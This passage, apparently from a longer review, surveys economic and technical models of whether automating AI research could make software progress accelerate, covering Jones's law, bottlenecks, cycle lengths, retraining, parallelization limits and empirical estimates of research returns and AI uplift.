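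The formula also breaks down soon after the 17 months. The total never exceeds about 19 months, no matter how many doublings are added, so software would become infinitely good within two months of reaching the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen in practice because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses the same problem. A million researchers cannot complete a chain of dependent steps a million times faster than one can.

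This limit may matter long before anything approaches infinity. Economists have tested Jones's law against technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, while the example begins with software that doubles every few months. The 17-month figure shows how strong the feedback would be if the law still held at that speed, but it is too unreliable to use as a forecast.

### More researchers or better ones

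The derivation assumes that labour grows in proportion to A, and how plausible this is depends on what A measures. If better software reduces the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run proportionally more copies of it. If better software reduces the compute needed to train a model, the developer can train a more capable one on the same chips, which gives it better researchers but not necessarily more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion in this second case, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Their example depends on this assumption because their estimates of λ and β come from data on training.

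Ord notes that recent models focus on making AI cheaper to run and says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

Tadepalli objects to measuring all research labour with a single number, because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that gains in capability may add more to the workforce than their model assumes.

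In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and people do those that AI cannot. Better software increases both capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of work a chip does on those tasks). With a fixed number of people and chips, progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets more done on the automated tasks, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, with less computing power for each.

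The tasks left to people limit the speed of research, but that limit may be much higher than it first appears. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks instantly. Thorstad's bottleneck argument allows no substitution between tasks, so it would limit research to ten times its old speed. Tadepalli assumes that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. With the degree of substitution he chooses, his formula gives a limit of about 6 times the output of the human staff when AI does half the tasks, and about 370 times when it does 90 per cent.

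The size of a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how well one kind of work can substitute for another, which nobody has measured reliably in AI research. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different Jones from the one who proposed the 1995 law, reaches a similar view of research in general. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

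In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. So full automation is not strictly necessary for an explosion, just as it is not sufficient. When he ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them, and slow gains in efficiency were usually the tighter constraint. But the model includes only the chips that run automated researchers, not the compute used for experiments, so the 49 per cent does not reflect the possibility that a shortage of experiments would prevent the acceleration.

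### Arrows and elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues use a diagram to try to avoid choosing a formula for how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce better algorithms. They think nobody knows the right formula, because it depends on how much additional intelligence helps research. In the diagram, an arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent.

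To find the strength of a loop, you multiply the elasticities along it. If several loops lead back to the same place, you add their strengths. With staff and hardware fixed, progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

Their baseline model has two loops. Algorithmic efficiency affects its own rate of improvement directly, because past discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. The following numbers are invented:

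- Through the direct effect, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency speeds up improvement by 0.3 per cent.
- A 1 per cent gain in efficiency also raises AI capabilities by 1.2 per cent.
- A 1 per cent gain in capabilities speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent.

The loop through AI has a strength of 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. Adding the direct effect of 0.3 gives a total of 0.9, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If AI systems become more useful to researchers and the last elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the loop's strength rises to 0.84, the total rises to 1.14, and progress accelerates.

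Jones's law with full automation is a special case. The direct effect is 1 − β, and the loop through automated labour adds λ. The total, which Ord calls r, is 1 + λ − β, and it is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

The diagram is more practical than the standard derivation because it applies while people still do much of the work. A company could in principle measure the elasticities now and track whether their total is approaching 1. But the elasticities may change, so a total above 1 this year does not guarantee acceleration next year. Tadepalli's model needs more assumptions about how research works, but he can use historical data that can't be used with the diagram.

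### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

A loop stalls when one of its elasticities falls, which tends to happen when another input becomes scarce. In the example above, suppose AI systems propose more ideas than the available compute can test. A further gain in capabilities would then speed up improvement by less, say 0.4 per cent instead of 0.7. The total would drop from 1.14 to 0.78, and the acceleration would end even though AI systems were still getting better.

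Human labour can have the same effect. If AI systems can write code and run tests but lack the judgement to choose good projects, more of them will only lengthen the queue for human decisions. Inference compute may also be a constraint, since better AI researchers are of limited use if the company cannot run enough of them.

Whether data will become a bottleneck is more disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anson Ho and co-authors, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, which suggests that it will not. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, the outcome depends partly on whether AI systems can produce good training material for their successors. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design the practice environments in which future models learn.

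The paper gives an extreme example for training compute, in which capabilities equal T, the amount of training compute, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100 and better algorithms raise A from 10 to 100, capabilities rise from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms make no difference until the company buys more chips.

But algorithms such as the transformer may work best at large scale only because researchers were looking for algorithms that do. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for ways to use it. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different algorithms and find them. Cunningham and colleagues raise both possibilities, which are hard to separate using historical data alone because computing power grew throughout the period.

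Uneven help from AI could produce a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends by itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement to that process reduces the total cost from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement reduces it to $50.5 million. Efficiency can't more than double unless AI also improves the other process.

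A single process may also have its own low limit on improvement. Kernels are small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. If a kernel already achieves 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, no researcher, human or automated, can more than double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

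They think growth spurts are very likely, so seeing AI improve one part of the process a hundredfold is not enough to conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Sceptics also cannot rule out an intelligence explosion by showing that an acceleration must end.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop through AI needs only the skills that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capabilities into narrow ones, which feed back into AI research, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities don't appear in the condition for accelerating algorithms, so narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones don't.

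For broad capabilities to accelerate too, improvements in algorithms must keep carrying over to them. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the total that measures how this carry-over changes as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, the total was 1.14. Suppose that each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the carry-over by 0.2 per cent, perhaps because practical work requires data that nobody has collected. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.14 − 0.2, or 0.94, so they do not accelerate even though algorithms and narrow skills do.

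Cunningham and colleagues admit that this clean division is a strong simplification. Faster progress in narrow skills would have real but very uneven economic effects, and a narrow system might discover something that quickly makes AI more broadly capable. Their example is an algorithm that lets a model learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use it. So a narrow acceleration may give the rest of society more time to prepare, but nobody can say how much.

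### The slower economic loops

All these models hold the stock of chips fixed, which is reasonable over a few months but not over several years, because the financial loop adds to that stock. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic study of this subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

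Two loops can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a stock of algorithms and a stock of chips. A 1 per cent improvement in the algorithms speeds up further algorithmic improvement by 0.7 per cent. It also brings in revenue that speeds up the growth of the chip stock by 0.4 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in chips speeds up the growth of the chip stock by 0.7 per cent and algorithmic improvement by 0.4 per cent.

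If only one stock grows, the total is 0.7, and growth slows. But if both stocks rise by 1 per cent, improvement in each speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues show that, for any number of industries, the combined strength of the technological and economic loops must overcome diminishing returns for growth to accelerate.

They also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth went to infinity within six years. The model must have stopped describing reality by then, as it must have by 19 months in the earlier example. The more useful finding is that a small amount of automation elsewhere can reinforce the software loop. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over tasks fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's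 conclusion about the shrinking human share.

Trammell and Korinek also conclude, in a review of the macroeconomic research, that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. Copying a factory is easier than finding a new idea in that the hundredth factory need not be harder to design than the first.

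Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* shows a similar pattern. It gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for the loop through better chip technology and about 80 per cent for the loop through producing more chips. These figures are researchers' judgements, supported only by qualitative arguments. If they are roughly right, the fastest loop is also the most likely to fail, and an acceleration that stalls in software could resume years later as new factories open.

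The economic loops have bottlenecks too. A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry cannot once its spending is large compared with the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In their diagram, this weakens the arrow from revenue to compute, however capable the AI systems become.

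## How the length of each cycle limits acceleration

Equations such as Jones's law treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement sped up research the moment someone found it. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, build it into an AI system and put that system to work before the next round of research can benefit. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He shows that AI capabilities can grow to infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

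### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) estimated when AI would reach six milestones. His estimates for self-improving AI ranged from 1991 to 2045. Ord takes a simple model of an intelligence explosion from the same article. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems took over the research behind this trend, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. The cycles would last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, which adds up to 4 years. After three and a half years, computers would be only eight times as fast as at the start, and the remaining six months would contain infinitely many doublings.

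Moravec (1999) puts the same idea into continuous equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He first assumes that people add to knowledge at a steady pace and that each addition multiplies computer speed, which gives exponential growth. He then assumes that computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. In his units, speed at time t is then 1 ÷ (1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

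In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) considers a rate of improvement equal to the current level raised to some power. The level reaches infinity at t = 1 with a power of 2, at t = 10 with a power of 1.1, and at t = 100 with a power of 1.01. In equations of this kind, any power above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time.

Ord also credits Moravec with showing that computers need not double in speed every cycle for their speed to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first cycle takes 2 years. If the tenth generation of computers is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, the cycles last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. If the tenth generation is instead a hundred times as fast and the hundredth ten thousand times as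 fast, all the cycles together take about 3.3 years. Speed needs to grow only slightly faster than in the first example for the total to be finite.

### A fixed cycle and a shrinking one

The table compares two invented processes that both start with an ability of 2. In the fixed process, every cycle takes 12 months and squares the ability. In the shrinking process, each cycle takes half as long as the one before but adds only 1 to the ability.

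| Cycles completed | Fixed: months elapsed | Fixed: ability | Shrinking: months elapsed | Shrinking: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 36 | 256 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 4.3 billion | 23.25 | 7 |
| 10 | 120 | A number with 309 digits | 23.98 | 12 |
| Infinitely many | Never | – | 24 | Infinite |

The fixed process makes enormous gains, but its ability is finite at every date because only a finite number of cycles have taken place. Although the shrinking process gains little in each cycle, its ability passes every finite number before the end of month 24.

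But the shrinking process can do this only with impossibly short cycles. Its 26th cycle would have to take less than a second, and its ability would still be only 28 when that cycle ended. If no cycle could take less than a day, ability would soon rise at a steady rate of one unit a day.

The fixed process also shows how generation time differs from doubling time. Its ability doubles once in the first 12-month cycle, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3. Doubling times can therefore fall towards zero even when ability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

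### Ord's two conditions

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the gain in ability from it. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total: Σ Tₙ < ∞. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
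- The gains add up to infinity: Σ ΔAₙ = ∞. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Meeting one condition, however easily, can't make up for failing the other. If the cycle lengths have no finite total, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date, however large the gains. If the gains have a finite total, ability can't rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many cycles. For example, gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on can't raise ability by more than 2.

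Ord gives two examples close to the dividing line. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of its current level. Ability grows far faster than under the squaring in the table, but it never becomes infinite, because the cycle times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, have no finite total. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to ability, yet ability becomes infinite. If its first cycle took a month, this would happen after about 101 months.

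Nobody could distinguish these two patterns of cycle lengths using a few years of rough measurements. Ord concludes that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about what happens later. Such data can still show that progress is speeding up, which is more useful to know than whether growth would reach infinity.

Even growth to infinity may be less dramatic than it sounds, depending on what is measured. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its failures on that task becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100 per cent, and it could still be bad at everything else.

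### Rapid growth without infinity

In the standard equations, where the rate of improvement depends on ability raised to a power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but a minimum cycle length prevents this. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring cycle lengths arbitrarily close to zero, so for models with separate cycles he calls growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite "the default". He is comparing kinds of explosive growth, not predicting that explosive growth will happen.

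This kind of growth could still be extremely fast. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. The measure would rise about 310-fold in a year if the pattern continued, but it would never become infinite.

A minimum cycle length could also produce an explosion in several phases, which Ord finds plausible. Suppose each cycle improves AI by half, and automation shortens the cycle from 12 months to a minimum of one month. Progress starts at 50 per cent a year and accelerates as the cycles get shorter. It stops accelerating once the cycles reach the minimum, but by then AI is improving about 130-fold a year. This continues until progress plateaus at some other limit, such as the best performance possible on the available chips.

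Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate, for example if automation made everything ten times faster and then had no further effect. In that case, governments would have hardly more time to respond than if progress did accelerate towards infinity.

### Training runs and retraining

Some cycles in AI research are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord expects such cycles to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to yield benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

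Training runs can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues consider them the most significant of the slow steps. But they take up only part of the current cycle. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), leading companies release new frontier models one to two years apart. If automation made everything except a three-month training run instantaneous, new models could arrive four to eight times as often. So even if training never got faster, automation could speed up AI progress a great deal once, but it could not keep shortening the cycle.

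Forethought expects training to get faster. When researchers find a way to train a model with half the computing power, the developer can train either a more capable model or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's central estimate is that, after full automation, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the training run must also take half as long, the developer needs one more doubling to shorten it, which makes six. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

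The delay from retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be very rapid. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining means it takes two. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Adding one for retraining would mean the pace reaches tenfold after about 23 months instead of about 17.

This analysis assumes that a training run that needs half as much computation can finish in half the time on the same chips. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips. The analysis also assumes that training keeps getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates. Cutting a 90-day run to less than a day would take seven halvings. If software doubles six times for each halving, it would be about four trillion times better by then.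 Software might well reach its limits first, unless the developer used more of its gains to shorten training.

Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly while a training run still takes 100 days. The developer uses half its chips for research and half for continuous training. With one set of assumptions, software becomes infinitely good after 16 months, compared with 5 months if improvements need no retraining. If the initial run takes 30 days, it takes 10 months. These figures illustrate how much retraining delays progress and are not forecasts. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs take 100 days at the start.

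The spreadsheet may overstate the effect of retraining because the comparison case uses all the chips for research, so some of the delay comes from having fewer chips for research. But it may also understate the effect because, in it, new training adds to the old model. The researcher Ege Erdil made a version in which developers must train each new model from scratch. Forethought describes the analysis as a rough research note.

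Companies can also improve an AI system without retraining it from scratch, by making it cheaper to run, giving it better tools or training it further on particular skills. Forethought leaves these improvements out of its models of AI progress and says they could allow a very fast explosion. Chan and colleagues also mention further training as a way around the delay, but say nobody knows how far it can go.

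### Research that must happen in sequence

Even without long training runs, some research has to wait for earlier results. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but when each experiment depends on the one before, finishing the series sooner takes faster chips or better methods.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar claim about thinking, arguing that new insights come one after another and that additional AI agents don't help to produce them. The claim about additional agents seems too strong, since they can explore different ideas and one may find something the others would have missed. Even if they didn't help, an AI system that thought a hundred times faster than a person could do a year of such thinking in less than four days. But if testing an idea requires a month-long experiment, faster thinking won't shorten the experiment.

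In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, introduces a less absolute limit. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. Jones's law has no such limit. If λ is 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, whatever tools they had.

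In Trammell's model, either the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work limits progress, whichever is scarcer. He calls the latter "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. If a company can run 20 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 19.9 million add nothing until the tools improve.

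The outcome depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard equations still apply. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being researched improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

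Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to an explosion. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. They could also become more intelligent, which may help even when adding more of them doesn't. But copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than you would expect from that many researchers.

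His argument also weakens the usual evidence for an explosion, which is that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. In Trammell's model, an explosion requires this, but it also requires the ceiling to rise fast enough, and he says researchers have barely studied how fast it rises. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools increase the number of agents that can usefully work together.

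## Measuring how strong the feedback is

To use any of these models, an analyst has to know how much progress additional research effort produces, whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments, and how much a more capable AI system adds to research. Several groups have tried to estimate these quantities from public data, and their results fall on both sides of the threshold for accelerating progress.

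### Returns to research effort

The exponents in Chan and colleagues' worked example come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated r, the returns to research effort, for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and output by using existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Roughly, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort.

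The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models at the top. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the data for those fields are also compatible with progress that fades even after full automation.

The data behind these figures are limited. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of software progress, and they assumed that the rate had been constant. With so little data, they had to start from a prior assumption about the likely values, and they chose one under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome. Counting papers also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. The true r is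 higher than the estimate if the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster.

They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's own staff and computing power after late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of OpenAI's research spending. With these weights, research effort grew slightly more than threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would probably raise r.

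All these numbers have a larger problem as predictors of a software explosion. The second method measures the return on people and compute together, and Ho and Whitfill also treat the paper count as a stand-in for both. But in the software loop, automation multiplies the labour while the stock of chips stays the same. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour contributes only a third of research effort, every estimate of r has to be cut to a third. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows down.

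Chan and colleagues don't apply this reduction, because their example assumes that compute is not a bottleneck. They define r as the return on labour alone and describe the measure as a count of published authors, which suggests that it measures labour. Whether the same estimates point to an explosion or a slowdown therefore depends on how much of the growth in research came from compute.

### Progress that needed more compute

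*I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a comment in an online debate, gives rough figures that show why the feedback is hard to measure. Algorithms have improved three- to fourfold a year, while research labour has grown by a factor of about 1.6 and hardware by a factor of 4. The returns to labour are high if labour was responsible for most of the improvement, but if hardware was, they are low and automated researchers would add little without more chips.

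*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find where that gain came from. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components had made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the design that preceded the transformer, had made it only 7.9 times more efficient. Even after the team added published estimates for improvements it could not test, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

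The rest seems to come from improvements that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7.

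With the smaller improvements included, the reconstructed total is 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it, measured in doublings. The original estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, a gap the team attributes to data, untested innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

The result means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design is the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same modern design each year with more compute. Its models appear to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency each year compared with an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything, and they gain nothing compared with a standard transformer. An estimate of r that credits researchers with this apparent progress is too high for a world in which the supply of chips has stopped growing.

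The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs to keep up, and the study stops in 2023, before the models that reason at length before answering. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion from historical data. They tested whether newer methods had changed how performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible. Their evidence covers hundreds of real models, which differ in many ways at once, while Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time but only in very small models. I'd be wary of treating either result as conclusive.

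An improvement that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in a small experiment, so a team that can afford only small experiments could miss it.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, researchers with little compute might still make good progress by choosing their experiments more carefully and running them at a small scale. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. If every promising idea needs a large test before anyone can rely on it, adding researchers without adding compute only produces a longer queue of untested ideas.

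Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this elasticity implies for software progress after full automation on a fixed stock of chips. The last column of the table applies their conditions to an r of 1.2 to 1.9, with labour making up a third of research effort.

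| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Result if r is 1.2 to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 | Progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share is above 1 | Progress slows, since the product is 0.4 to 0.63 |
| Below 1 | New ideas get easier to find as software improves | Progress eventually slows |

Whitfill and Wu think the condition in the bottom row is fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

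The estimate of the elasticity comes from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years in total, give an estimated elasticity of 2.58. This means that when labour became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee rose by 2.58 per cent. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

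But if researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, the number of such tests a company can afford may be a better measure than the amount of computation it uses. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as computation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. When experiments are counted instead of computation, the estimate falls to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no further progress.

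Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, on the complements side of the line, when they calculated compute prices another way, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Whitfill and Wu later helped write Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

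The dispute therefore depends on whether experiments must grow along with the best models. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, which should let automated researchers run more of them on the same chips. This helps if experiments can stay the same size. But if a company uses a tenfold gain in efficiency to build a correspondingly stronger model, and must then test its next ideas on models of that strength, it can run no more tests than before.

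Researchers may instead learn to draw conclusions from smaller tests. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But this boost happens only once, unless AI systems keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small ones. Chan and colleagues think such improvements are plausible, and note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models.

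Even if labour and compute are complements, progress may speed up a lot before it reaches a limit. Tom Davidson, an economist who helped develop the network model described earlier, gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. Progress couldn't accelerate forever, but a year's worth could take less than two weeks. With an elasticity close to zero, the same researchers would add almost nothing. The size of the elasticity therefore matters as much as whether it is above or below 1.

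### How much AI speeds up researchers

The quantities so far describe what would happen after full automation. To judge how strong the feedback is today, analysts also need the uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise researchers' output.

In early 2025, a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed a lot since then. More recent figures, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, are much higher. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4 times among its own staff, in a document accompanying its model Claude Mythos Preview.

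These figures can't be compared directly, because the trial measured productivity while the surveys asked people to estimate their own, and the respondents came from different groups. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the sizes hard to interpret, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Counts of output are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code vary greatly in value, and some have none.

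Research as a whole also speeds up less than the individual tasks AI helps with. Suppose a researcher spends 60 per cent of the week writing code, and AI makes that part four times as fast. The week's work now takes 55 per cent of a week, so the researcher becomes about 1.8 times as productive. Research also needs experiments, which use compute. If labour makes up a third of research effort and can partly replace compute, as in the middle row of the table, quadrupling all the labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.6.

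Researchers can also give AI agents a real research problem and measure what they achieve. In a METR study from July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues think this suggests that agents use up the easy discoveries and then stall. However, the agents' results came from a single run on one small problem, and a newer model might get further before it stalls.

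### Calculating the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the available numbers for a rough test of whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One calculation uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year and assumes that research effort does too, because staff at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives a return of about 1. Unlike the r that Chan and colleagues define, this figure counts people and compute together. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a return of 1 on all inputs corresponds to only about a third on labour alone, so comparing it directly with an r of 1.2 to 1.9 would be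 misleading.

The second quantity is how much capabilities respond to better algorithms. The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. The response is about 6.5, which means doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

The remaining quantity is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. They have almost no evidence about its size, but they can calculate how large it would need to be. With the other two quantities at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

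When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the score rises by 4.5 points. If each point adds about 15 per cent to research effort, that effort roughly doubles. With a return of 1, this is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, even though new ideas have become harder to find. If each point adds more, growth speeds up.

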